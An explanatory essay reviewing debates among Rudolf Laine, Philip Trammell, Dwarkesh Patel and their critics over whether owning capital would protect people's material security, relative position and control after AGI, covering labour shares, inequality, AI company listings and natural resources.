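# Whether owning capital would protect people after AGI: the arguments of Rudolf Laine, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel

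## Why would AI raise the share of income that goes to owners of capital?

Most households live on wages. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do nearly all the work people now do for pay, could take those wages away and leave people to live on what they own or what others give them. Since the end of 2024, economists and writers on AI have argued over whether owning capital would protect people then, and two essays have shaped much of the argument.

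Rudolf Laine, who writes as L Rudolf L, published the earlier essay online on 28 December 2024 under two titles, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* and *Capital, AGI, and human ambition*. Laine was answering people who say that money won't matter after AGI. Laine argues that talent is hard to buy at present because gifted people are rare, hard to recognise and often committed to their own projects. An AI that does research is software, so anyone who can pay for the chips can run copies of the best one. Money would therefore buy results more directly than it does now, while most people would lose the leverage that their work gives them over employers and governments. Many readers took this as advice about saving, so Laine later added a note explaining that the main point was that AI which replaces labour weakens society's incentive to care about people and entrenches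 those who already hold power.

In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They start from an argument the French economist Thomas Piketty made in a 2013 book, that inequality tends to grow over generations until a shock such as a large war interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past but will probably be true once AI and robots are advanced. Unless states redistribute wealth, they argue, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs, and within that group to those who save the most.

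Capital might protect a person's material security (having enough to live well), relative position (their share of total wealth) and control (their power to influence what institutions, states and AI systems do). Laine worries mainly about control, and grants that sufficiently strong AI would probably produce enough for everyone to live comfortably. Trammell and Patel write mostly about relative position. All their conclusions depend on the economic claim that income would move from people who work to people who own capital.

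### Hammers and hands

Labour is human effort, mental or physical. Capital is everything else that is productive, including a barber's chair and scissors, factories, data centres, software, and financial claims on these things. The labour share is the fraction of an economy's income that goes to workers as wages, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners as profit, rent and interest. In a June 2026 conversation with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel put the labour share at about 60% over several centuries. Trammell and Patel give a historical range of 20% to 40% for the capital share in developed countries, though one recent measure for American non-farm businesses has reached 44%.

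Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean a world in which machines could make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and in which capital is abundant. People might still work, and might even earn high wages, but production would not need them. Trammell and Patel make no forecast themselves, but cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median date for machines able to automate all human work was just after 2100. By November 2026, many forecasts had moved to much earlier dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought this was at least most of a decade away. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance of roughly this happening by the end of 2027. Tadepalli (2026) reports and disputes that figure in *I don't expect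 superintelligence in 2027*. The researcher Ege Erdil's median for full automation was still 2040.

As long as capital needs labour to be useful, each extra unit of it adds less than the one before. A worker with two hands gains a lot from the first hammer and very little from the third. Someone who saves and buys more capital raises their own income, but also slightly lowers every other owner's return and raises wages, because labour is worth more when capital is plentiful. Trammell and Patel compare the owners to people who own the only wells in a desert. Any one of them gains by digging another well, but if they all keep digging until water is abundant, its price falls by more than the quantity has grown, and together they earn less than they did at the start.

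Economists call capital and labour gross complements when accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income, and gross substitutes when it raises that share. Robots that can do the work of human hands would be substitutes. The thousandth robot would be nearly as useful as the first, since it would not need a worker to operate it.

The elasticity of substitution, s, puts a number on this. An elasticity of 2 means that when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of equipment, firms use about 2% more equipment per worker. In the textbook production function where s is constant, and where each factor earns what its last unit adds to output, the return on capital relative to the wage varies as (K/L)^(−1/s), with K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Multiplying by K/L turns this ratio of prices into a ratio of incomes:

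capital share ÷ labour share = c × (K/L)^((s−1)/s)

Here c is a constant that depends on the technology. The exponent is negative when s is below 1 and positive when s is above 1, so accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income in the first case and raises it in the second. Suppose capital starts with 40% of income and capital per worker then rises tenfold.

| Elasticity s | Exponent | Capital share ÷ labour share, before and after | Capital share after |
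|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.67, then 0.07 | 6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67, then 0.67 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67, then 2.11 | 68% |

If s = 2, a hundredfold rise in capital per worker would take capital's share of income to 87%, and a thousandfold rise would take it to about 95%. The share would approach 100% only if capital per worker grew without limit, and much of the later dispute is about whether that would happen.

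### Was Piketty wrong about the past?

Piketty's account of history depends on s, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, being above 1. The rich save more and earn better returns, so they accumulate capital faster than others, but this widens the gap in incomes only if capital's share of income doesn't fall as the capital stock grows. Trammell and Patel agree with the many economists who think this account is wrong about the past.

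Trammell and Patel's simplest reason for thinking that production has needed both capital and labour is that the capital share stayed roughly constant for centuries. This would be a coincidence if capital and labour were substitutes, but it is unsurprising if they are used together, just as spending is split steadily between left shoes and right shoes. A review by Knoblach and colleagues (2019) of 2,419 direct estimates from 77 studies also found that capital does not replace labour easily, at least in the United States. Trammell and Patel add that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. A firm with a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots would instead gain ten times as much from making the robots 1% better as from making the workers 1% better. Finally, if capital had been able to accumulate usefully on its own, each improvement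 in technology should have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the richest economies has been fairly steady.

Trammell and Patel find only one piece of evidence against the view that capital and labour are complements. In the middle of the twentieth century, Britain and France had less capital relative to output than before or since. If capital and labour are complements, capital's share should have been unusually high in those years, but it dipped. Trammell and Patel offer several explanations, one being that both countries regulated capital heavily at the time. Another comes from Matthew Rognlie (2014), who argued that the anomaly disappears if you correct for depreciation and the changing price of capital goods, and leave out housing. A house provides shelter without anyone working in it, so there is no reason to expect it to complement labour as a lathe does. On Rognlie's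 figures, the stock of capital and capital's share did move in opposite directions.

The constant share is weaker evidence than it looks. By the rule above, a constant share alongside ever more capital per worker would point to an s of exactly 1. Economists who put s below 1 also have to argue that technology multiplied what each worker could do, so that capital per *effective* worker hardly rose. This is reasonable, but their case then depends more on the estimates of s than on the shoe example.

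All of this evidence comes from machines that still needed people somewhere, so none of it bears directly on full automation. In the June 2026 conversation with Patel, Trammell observed that in a sense nothing has yet been completely automated. Even for computers and electronics made in the United States, capital's share is only about 50% once labour further down the supply chain is counted. Trammell and Patel's case about the future therefore starts from a premise about technology. If machines can do the workers' part of the job as well as the tools', adding more machines no longer pulls returns down and wages up, as it used to. Someone more confident that this happened in the past should expect a bigger change from full automation.

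### Would capital's share go all the way?

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts most of this argument in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will make it easy to substitute capital for labor and that capital's share of income will rise, perhaps from 30% to 70%, but disputes the final inference that a rising share will reach 100%.

Labour's share of income could reach zero if capital and labour became perfect substitutes, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them was infinite and people had no comparative advantage in anything. Albrecht thinks an elasticity above 1 is very different from an infinite one. If the elasticity is above 1 but finite, workers still earn something, and their share vanishes only if capital grows without bound relative to labour. That would require savers to keep wanting to add machines forever.

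Savers add a machine when it earns enough to cover its depreciation and compensate them for waiting. Albrecht puts the reward for waiting at 3–5% a year. Depreciation is harder to estimate for AI hardware, because a chip loses value when a better one comes out, long before it breaks. Albrecht considers 30% a year plausible, which with 3% for waiting gives a required return of 33%. For capital's share to approach 100%, each additional machine must earn that return, however many already exist. If the return falls below that level, perhaps because land or energy runs short, accumulation stops and capital's share settles below 100%, at a level such as 70% or 80%.

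Albrecht is right that easy substitution is not enough, and that capital also has to become much more productive. When s is above 1, the return on capital falls towards a floor above zero, but the floor can be low. Suppose the capital stock is worth three years of output and earns 40% of income, a return of about 13% before depreciation. With s = 2 and no other change in technology, the floor in the textbook production function is about 5%, which is less than ordinary depreciation plus the return people ordinarily require for waiting. A return of 33% means, roughly, that machines can produce their own value again in three years. Trammell and Patel have in mind robot factories that build robot factories, and in one illustration they use an interest rate of 100%. Nobody has data on whether that is realistic.

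A hurdle near 33% seems to fit a fast transition better than the distant future. Machines become obsolete because newer ones do the same work for less money. While that continues, the same savings buy more machine capacity every year, and because the hurdle is a percentage of the machine's price, the amount each unit of machine work has to earn keeps shrinking. If progress stops, so does obsolescence, and the hurdle drops to physical wear, which Albrecht suggests might be 5%, plus impatience.

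On 9 January 2026, the day after Albrecht's essay appeared, Trammell and Patel added the note that makes abundant capital part of their definition of full automation. Albrecht's argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that full automation in this sense will happen, but it does not show that their conclusion would be wrong if it did. People who depend on wages would still have little reason for comfort, since a capital share of 80% would leave labour with about a third of its present share.

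### Goods that people want from people

Another objection is that customers may not want machines to do everything, even if machines could. Some goods are human-intrinsic: people value them partly because a person provides them. A live concert is the usual example. Ben Thompson made this argument in *AI and the Human Condition* (January 2026), published in his newsletter, Stratechery. He expects listeners to keep preferring podcasts by people, mistakes included, and good AI art to make human art more valuable because a person made it. He also expects courtship and status to sustain an economy of their own, since nobody will impress a partner with something any robot could make.

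Alex Imas, who works on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, develops this idea in *What will be scarce?* He describes a "relational sector" that includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and the arts. When machines made farming cheap, people spent the savings on things other than food. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes account for over 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices for the rest. If richer people want more human contact, cheap machine-made goods should shift spending towards it. Imas and Graelin Mandel also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-generated one by 21%. This is decent evidence that people treat AI work as reproducible, though it is little help in judging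 how large a whole sector could become. Imas accepts that labour's share may well fall, and claims only that it should remain a substantial part of the economy.

The neatest argument for a high labour share comes from someone who doesn't believe the conclusion. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, imagines consumers whose wellbeing is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is now the quantity of machine-made goods they consume and L the quantity of human services. These people hardly care about human services. Machines alone can bring them close to 10 units of wellbeing, and people can never add more than 1. But prices follow marginal utility, the value of one more unit, which is 10e^(−K) for machine goods and e^(−L) for human ones. Multiplying each by its quantity gives spending. With L fixed at 1, labour's share is about 9% when K = 1, 52% when K = 5 and 99% when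 K = 10. Machine goods become so plentiful that another doubling of them is worth next to nothing, and consumers spend nearly all their money on the one thing that has stayed scarce.

Trammell still expects labour's share to fall towards zero, mainly because he thinks the K in this example is too simple. Natural beaches, historical artefacts, patented products and newly invented goods are scarce too, and people could spend their money on any of these instead of human services. In the United States today, mining makes up 1.2% of GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%. Some goods, such as weapons, lawyers and cybersecurity, also keep their value because buyers need more of them than their rivals have.

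Performers also compete for people's time. As other ways of spending an evening improve, people may turn down a concert even if it is free. Trammell compares attending to riding a slow, bumpy horse when there is a car outside.

The most important argument concerns new goods. Trammell suggests that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would then spend everything on singers. The share spent on singers is still close to nothing today, because people invented goods such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Trammell represents this by replacing the first term above with N(1 − e^(−K/N)), where N rises as new goods arrive. If N keeps pace with K, and L is again 1, labour's share is 1/(1 + K). At K = 10 that is 9%, compared with 99% in the earlier calculation, even though the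 preference for human company is the same. At K = 100 it is 1%. AI would presumably speed up the invention of new goods.

Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison. In the June 2026 conversation that Patel hosted, Imas gave the example of a doctor. Machines could do most of the doctor's tasks, such as filling in insurance forms, while patients still paid extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis and offer support. Jobs of this broad kind already employ nearly 50 million Americans. Imas and Trammell both appeal to a study by Joachim Hubmer (2023), which found that richer American households spend relatively more on labour-intensive goods, but that labour's share has fallen anyway because new technology kept creating uses for capital. I think this narrowly favours Trammell for the long run, since labour's share fell even though the tendency Imas relies on was present throughout.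 Imas could still be right for decades. Imas concedes that nobody has collected the data that would settle the question, namely how much people would pay to keep a human in each kind of service.

Capital's share of income also depends on who holds the wealth. Some people always want more capital, whether to explore space, to fund the creation of happy artificial minds, or just to be the richest. They will tend to save more than people who would rather hire musicians, so in time they will account for most spending.

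Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If total income grew twentyfold while labour's share dropped from 60% to 6%, workers would together earn twice as much as before and be more materially secure, though much poorer relative to owners of capital. Trammell thinks the most straightforward models predict rising wages, because people can gain from trading with robots unless robots are better at everything by the same proportion. Italians likewise earn more by trading with the rest of the world than they would alone. But he also thinks wages could fall to zero if people came to prefer the machine's version of everything, even when the human version was free. Patel adds that firms might build whole production lines around AI workers that think thousands of times faster than people, and fitting a human into such a line could cost more than the human's work was worth.

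## Would social mobility end, and would small owners fall behind large ones?

Work is how a few people who start with little become rich or powerful. That route could disappear after AGI even if wages survived. Laine expects it to disappear because money would become much better at buying results.

### Talent that money can copy

At present, rich backers often lose to poorer rivals with better people. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX. By 2024 Blue Origin employed almost as many people as SpaceX, but SpaceX was far ahead. SpaceX also had wealthy investors and large government contracts, so the Wright brothers are a clearer example. A century earlier, they ran a bicycle shop and beat Samuel Langley's well-funded project to build an aeroplane. Venture capital exists because investors believe that a few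 gifted founders can beat much richer companies.

An investor who can't tell a great researcher from a good one now has to guess, or join the bidding once the researcher is famous. If anyone could copy AI workers, the investor could wait until one system made a breakthrough and then pay for a thousand copies of it, with competition keeping the price down. An AI mathematician would also check routine code all day, whereas the best human mathematicians want to work on beautiful problems.

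Laine considers how AI would affect the routes by which outsiders have risen. Founding a company is easier for now, because AI tools let a small team do more. Later, a venture capital fund could skip the founder and pay for hundreds of start-ups run by AI. Laine wrote in 2024 that human achievement in the hard sciences would probably end within a few years, because AI improves fastest where answers are easy to mark right or wrong. He is less sure about thinkers such as Keynes and Hayek, who gained influence by persuading people of a worldview. But he suspects that their ideas stood out partly because genius was rare, and that a flood of AI-made ideologies would keep any single one from being noticed. Founders of new religions would have the same problem.

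Military adventurers have had little chance since Napoleon, because modern armies need a large industrial base. AI might make coups easier, since fewer people would have to go along with them, or harder, since software can restrict who gives orders. Politics would probably change least, because most voters want human politicians and politicians write the rules. Laine suggests that someone with political talent should join an organisation outside government, where fewer rivals have that talent, and wait for AI employees to make technical knowledge unnecessary.

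Rich organisations also lose to small ones for reasons other than talent. They protect the products they already sell, and they take months to make decisions. Copyable workers might not fix these problems, and a small company could hire the same ones. Laine's conclusion therefore also requires that whoever can afford the most copies usually wins. This seems likely in drug discovery or warfare, where more attempts mean more successes, and less likely where a good idea needs only a few workers to carry it out.

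Laine also assumes that nothing would equalize wealth beforehand. He relies on *The Great Leveler*, in which the historian Walter Scheidel concluded that large falls in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever from deliberate policy. In Laine's best case, the world would resemble a richer and far more static Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone would live well, but almost nobody could move up, and people would be important because of what a relative did before AGI, such as an uncle's work on the technical staff at OpenAI.

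Laine did not want readers to respond to his essay by rushing to get rich. He cares more about humanity's collective position, people's agency and the chance of social change than about differences in wealth between individuals. He accepts that AGI raises the stakes of personal finance over the next two to ten years. But he would be sad if anyone took a job in quantitative finance because of the essay, since he thinks the years before AGI may be the last good time to attempt something ambitious.

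### Why the gap would widen

Laine expects the ranking of fortunes to freeze. Trammell and Patel expect the distances between them to grow as well.

Trammell and Patel start with current inequality in the United States. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They first gave 0.83 for wealth, from a UBS report, but replaced it after the report went offline because they suspected an error. About 25% of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

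If all income came from capital, and everyone held their wealth in a single fund that owned all capital, incomes would be as unequal as wealth is now, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.75. But people own different assets. Homes make up much of poorer households' wealth, whereas AI would mainly raise the earnings of companies. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of public stocks, the next 9% own 39%, and the bottom half own 1%. That gives a Gini of about 0.9 even if stocks are divided equally within each group, and Trammell and Patel think the true figure is well above this. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stocks at all. Ownership of private companies is typically even more concentrated.

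The rise in inequality would be very large, but it could happen once and then stop. Trammell and Patel think income inequality would settle at a Gini of perhaps 0.95 if, after full automation, everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. The highest figure on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. But the rich have historically saved more of their income than the poor, and they often earn higher returns. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Full automation would also end the wage increases that used to compensate people with little capital when the rich accumulated more.

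Suppose, using invented numbers, that a large owner starts with $100 million, earns 20% a year and saves 90% of that income. A small owner starts with $100,000, earns 15% and saves half. After 20 years, the large fortune has grown about 27-fold, to $2.7 billion, and the small one about fourfold, to $425,000. The small owner is materially more secure, with $32,000 a year to spend instead of $7,500, but has fallen further behind the large owner, who began 1,000 times as rich and is now about 6,400 times as rich.

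The table changes the small owner's return and saving rate separately.

| Small owner's return | Share of income saved | Yearly growth | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 50% | 7.5% | 4.2-fold |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 6.7-fold |
| 15% | 90% | 13.5% | 12.6-fold |
| 20% | 90% | 18% | 27.4-fold |

With these numbers, the small owner would gain more from saving at the large owner's rate than from access to the large owner's investments. But someone with $100,000 earns only $15,000 from it at first, and can hardly save 90% of that without other money to live on.

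### Private markets and the listings of 2026

Trammell and Patel attribute unequal returns mainly to differences in access to private companies. Much of each year's growth comes from young firms that expand quickly by taking customers from established ones. While such a firm is private, only its founders, early employees and private investors share directly in its growth. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

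The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in intangible assets such as unpublished technology. Small investors can't judge what these are worth, so they offer less for a share than a large fund that can send in experts, which gives the company less reason to list on a stock exchange. It would have even less reason to list if a few people held nearly all the money. Trammell and Patel accept that AI could reverse the trend by making intangibles easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

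Two of the largest AI developers listed on the stock market in 2026. Trammell and Patel had used Elon Musk's xAI as their example of a company closed to ordinary savers, since the sultan of Oman could invest in it directly but an American with a 401(k), a workplace retirement account, could not. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, joined the Nasdaq exchange in June. According to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026), funds tracking MSCI's indices had to buy the stock within ten trading days, whether or not their savers wanted it.

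Anthropic followed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes as the largest initial public offering in history. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for retail investors. In *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (2026), Revell expects index funds to bring the stock into 401(k) accounts over time. OpenAI had not listed by June, although Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), thought OpenAI was likely to publish its own filing before Anthropic set a price. Savers can own a little of OpenAI indirectly by holding Microsoft shares.

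These listings weaken the claim that small investors will be shut out, but they came late in the companies' growth. At its first-day high, Anthropic was worth more than $2 trillion. Founders, staff and earlier backers had already taken the gains up to the offer price of $83 a share. The stock opened at $111.50 and was near $95 by mid-afternoon, so anyone who bought at the opening price had lost about 15% within hours. One day's trading matters little for a pension, but the more lasting problem is that a company worth trillions has much less room to multiply in value than it had as a start-up.

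The shares also give small investors very little control. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes how this works at Anthropic. The public buys Class A shares, which together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with the other 50.1%. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. In its October filing, Anthropic warned that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

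At SpaceX, the public's shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the filing for its listing, put Musk's voting power after the sale at about 82.4%. CII (2026), which represents institutional investors, objected in a letter to the company that Class B holders would also elect 51% of the directors on their own as long as any Class B share existed.

Small shareholders could do well from AI without having any say over it. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whom Lichtenberg cites, found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they could keep their say over the company because their controlling share has no economic rights.

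### Heirs, risk and poor countries

Self-made fortunes increase inequality within a generation, but they also stop the heirs of older fortunes from owning everything. Under full automation, software would do the work of entrepreneurs, and investors could own that software and leave it to their children.

Wages also spread wealth between generations. Young people save part of their pay, and their savings become capital that makes the next generation's work more valuable. Without wages, children's wealth would eventually depend on how much their parents owned per child and what share they passed on. Knowledge, upbringing and genes would no longer help, and a family that spent its fortune could almost never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly. Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. American law generally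 requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, which would hardly slow the growth of a fund earning several times that.

Trammell and Patel argue that if everyone saved at the same rate and had the same investments to choose from, people who invested roughly by the Kelly rule would almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much to stake on a bet. It maximises the expected logarithm of a person's wealth, which gives the fastest typical growth over a long series of bets. For a bet that pays even money and wins 60% of the time, the formula gives a stake of 20% of one's wealth each round, and wealth typically grows by about 2% a round. Staking 5% gives growth of less than 1%. Staking everything has the highest average payoff, but a single loss wipes the gambler out, and the chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.6%.

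They advise people who aren't yet rich, and who care about their place in the wealth distribution, to take unusual risks, but add that such people will probably go bust. A small owner who follows this advice gives up material security for a slim chance of moving up in the distribution.

Poor countries could also lose their way of catching up. Over the past 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported equipment and methods could quickly make their workers more productive. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 2021 that this kind of growth stops once machines can replace the workers. Countries' incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person they started with. A few places rich in energy might do better, and American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil. Laine adds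 that rich countries would lose their main economic reason to admit immigrants, so people in poor countries would find it harder to emigrate.

### Scott Alexander's replies

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, published on Astral Codex Ten in early 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander gave reasons why Laine's frozen hierarchy might not last. Large families have broken up many fortunes. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild gets a sixteenth of the fortune. After AGI, artificial wombs and robot nannies could let a rich person have thousands of children.

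Alexander doubts that this would matter much, because other rich people would keep their families small. High returns weaken the effect further. Splitting a fortune among four children every 30 years cancels out growth of 4.7% a year, but the large owner's fortune in the illustration above grows at 18% a year. After 30 years, each of that owner's four children would inherit about 36 times the original fortune.

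Basic income is a more promising route for people who start with nothing. Alexander imagines a government that pays everyone $50,000 a year while investments grow a thousandfold each year. Someone who invested half of the payment would have $25 million a year later. They would no longer be poor, although a billionaire would by then have $1 trillion, 40,000 times as much.

At more ordinary returns, a basic income could also let small owners live on the payment and reinvest everything their capital earned, a possibility Alexander doesn't mention. If a small owner did this and earned 20% a year, while someone 1,000 times richer earned the same return and spent half of it, the small owner would catch up in about 79 years. If the small owner earned only 15% while the richer one still earned 20%, it would take about 155 years. So the hierarchy need not be permanent, although small owners could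 overtake only richer owners whose spending made their wealth grow more slowly. Trammell and Patel's conclusion allows for some of this movement, since they expect the most determined savers to win.

Compounding also favours people who start early. Alexander imagines a society a thousand years after AGI in which eight billion people born before AGI are still alive, alongside 92 billion born since. The older group could have been investing for centuries, so the widest gap might be between generations. Trammell and Patel also expect inequality between generations to grow, because the young would have no wages to save. But Alexander thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax fortunes more heavily once the economy no longer needed rich people to work or invest.

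By 2026 people in Silicon Valley were telling each other that they had only a few years left to escape the "permanent underclass". Alexander's second reply, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, published on Astral Codex Ten, addresses well-off people there who fear missing out on vast wealth. He thinks most futures end in either extinction or plenty for all, and that in only a few do a handful of oligarchs own everything. He argues that ordinary people would be fine even then. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so in Alexander's worst case a person would still own a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Alexander would rather people used these years to do something that future historians might admire.

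The joke depends on enormous growth and on the generosity of the rich. Laine had made a similar calculation. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, their wealth would have to double about 16 times before the gift could provide everyone on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000. That would take four years if their wealth doubled every three months, but 160 years if it doubled once a decade, and people without wages would need something else to live on in the meantime.

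Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander about relative position. In *Dos Capital*, his reply to Trammell and Patel, he writes that he would happily take a thousand times his present wealth and freedom from ageing while other people owned galaxies. But he accepts one good argument against extreme inequality, that enough wealth soon becomes power. Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, doubts that even the rich would be safe, because a state could seize their AI systems and the systems would resume work immediately.

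## Could small holdings keep pace with the price of land and energy?

A small owner who falls far behind the rich could still live well if their savings covered housing, food and heating. Neither Laine nor Trammell and Patel work out what these would cost a household after AGI. Laine assumes that growth would make comfort affordable, while Trammell and Patel discuss which assets would gain value and how much income would eventually go to landowners.

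### Sixteen doublings

L Rudolf L supports the claim about comfort with the calculation in which American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to people abroad. Giving $500,000 to each of 8 billion people would take $4 quadrillion, so the billionaires would need a combined $400 quadrillion. That is about 70,000 times their implied starting wealth of roughly $6 trillion, so their wealth would have to double about 16 times.

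Laine measures these doublings in purchasing power for human needs. This choice matters because a fortune invested in robots and data centres might double 16 times when measured in machine-made goods while housing, food and energy became more expensive. If these necessities rose a hundredfold in price relative to everything else, the fortune would have to double nearly seven more times before the gift could buy the same standard of living. Those extra doublings would take less than two years if wealth doubled every three months, but 66 years if it doubled once a decade.

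Laine gives two reasons why people might lack even material comfort. Growth could be much slower than in the most extreme scenarios, or the transition could disempower much of the world's population, in which case the wealth it creates might not reach them.

### Houses and pasture

The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain very little value from automation, because it isn't used to make computers, robots or energy. The very rich might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but they wouldn't want family homes around Kansas City.

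Most of a house's price usually comes from the building, which slowly wears out, or from its location near other people, which Trammell and Patel think will matter less. Land far from cities is cheap. Pasture in Montana costs about $920 an acre, so the median American house price of $411,000 would buy over 400 acres.

A house is therefore a poor way to profit from AI, but it is better protection against rising costs. People who own their home outright pay no rent, however high rents go. Even if the home's price never rises, owning it makes them more materially secure, though no better off relative to others. A family that sold its home to buy shares would give up this protection for a stake in growth. Tenants don't have this protection, and homeowners still have to pay for food, power and repairs.

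The Montana price is also only today's price. Trammell and Patel accept that land could become far more valuable if people started covering the world with solar panels and robot factories. Neither needs to be near a city, so remote pasture might gain more value than suburban plots. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, expects things in fixed supply, including land on Earth and authentic art, to rise greatly in value if humanity grows and spreads through space. This doesn't worry him much, because he thinks of land on Earth as a prestige good. That is reasonable if most people can live comfortably elsewhere, but less so if they still depend on that land for food and housing.

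### How much income could go to natural resources?

The natural resource share is the fraction of total income paid for using land, minerals, energy sources and other things people cannot produce. Trammell and Patel put it at about 5% of world income and think it may stay low for a long time, but they presume it would rise to 100% as technology matured and solar panels and robot factories filled the world. Land counts as capital in their essay, so capital's share of income could stay near 100% while most of that income moved from people who own machines to people who own land.

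Trammell and Patel take their figure for natural resources' share of income from *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024), which examines whether a larger population makes people richer or poorer. Eden and Kuruc find that natural resources earn less than 5% of world income, and about 3% in recent years, with no trend over the past half-century. They count fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture, but not the land under cities. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that including urban land would make the share much higher. The omission matters for household costs because city rents are partly payments for land.

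Since 1970 the world's population has doubled and its stock of machines and buildings has grown even faster, while the use of farmland, timber and other natural resources has grown much less. If resources were hard to replace, their growing scarcity should have raised their share of income, but that share shows no trend. Eden and Kuruc conclude that the elasticity of substitution between natural resources and everything else is about 1, which would keep the share constant however scarce resources became. They say they have little confidence that this holds for populations far larger than any in history.

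Robots could take the economy well beyond that experience, because each robot, like an additional worker, needs materials and energy. The table applies Eden and Kuruc's formula to a starting share of 3%. Each column shows the share after labour and machines together have multiplied relative to natural resources.

| Elasticity | Tenfold | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
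| 0.8 | 5% | 9% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 76% | 97% |

An elasticity of 1 would be hard to tell from one of 0.8 using past data. If labour and machines had tripled relative to resources, an elasticity of 0.8 would have raised resources' share only from 3% to about 4%, and swings in fuel prices could easily hide a change that small.

Resource-saving inventions make the past even harder to interpret. Eden and Kuruc cite work by Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, who showed that resources can be very hard to replace in the short run and still earn a steady share of income if inventors find ways to use less of whatever is scarce. Trammell notes that people have long made such advances, moving from animal power to coal, oil, gas and solar energy, and learning to grow food on less land. He puts natural resources first in his list of scarce goods that could one day dominate GDP, but thinks they are a long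 way from doing so. AI would presumably speed up both such inventions and the growth that makes them necessary.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, describe how the owners of natural resources could receive all the gains from growth. In their model, machines can perfectly replace workers, and both need natural resources to produce anything. Investors add machines until the return falls to the minimum they require, and competition with machines then fixes wages too. If technology improves further, neither machine owners nor workers can charge more for what they supply, so the whole benefit goes to the resource owners. Savers still earn a normal return, but they share in the gains only if they own some land or minerals.

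Yet in the same paper Korinek and Stiglitz thought AI would probably lower total demand for energy and natural resources, for example by making transport networks and data centres more efficient. They worried that this would make oil-exporting countries poorer. They wrote this in February 2021, before the boom in data centres, though they already described data centres running advanced AI as "quite energy hungry". Their two positions are compatible if efficiency matters most in the early years and scarcity matters only much later. Trammell and Patel expect roughly the same sequence.

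Scarce land could reduce wages as well as raise costs. In a forum post on wages under full automation, Trammell considers an economy where robots substitute perfectly for people. In this economy, output rises only with the square root of the total work done by people and robots, for instance because they share a fixed amount of land. If total work rises a hundredfold, output rises tenfold, and the pay for a given piece of work falls to a tenth of its former level. Trammell thinks this effect is weak now because natural resources earn so little. If it became strong, land would be getting expensive just as people most needed their savings.

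### How much would a household need?

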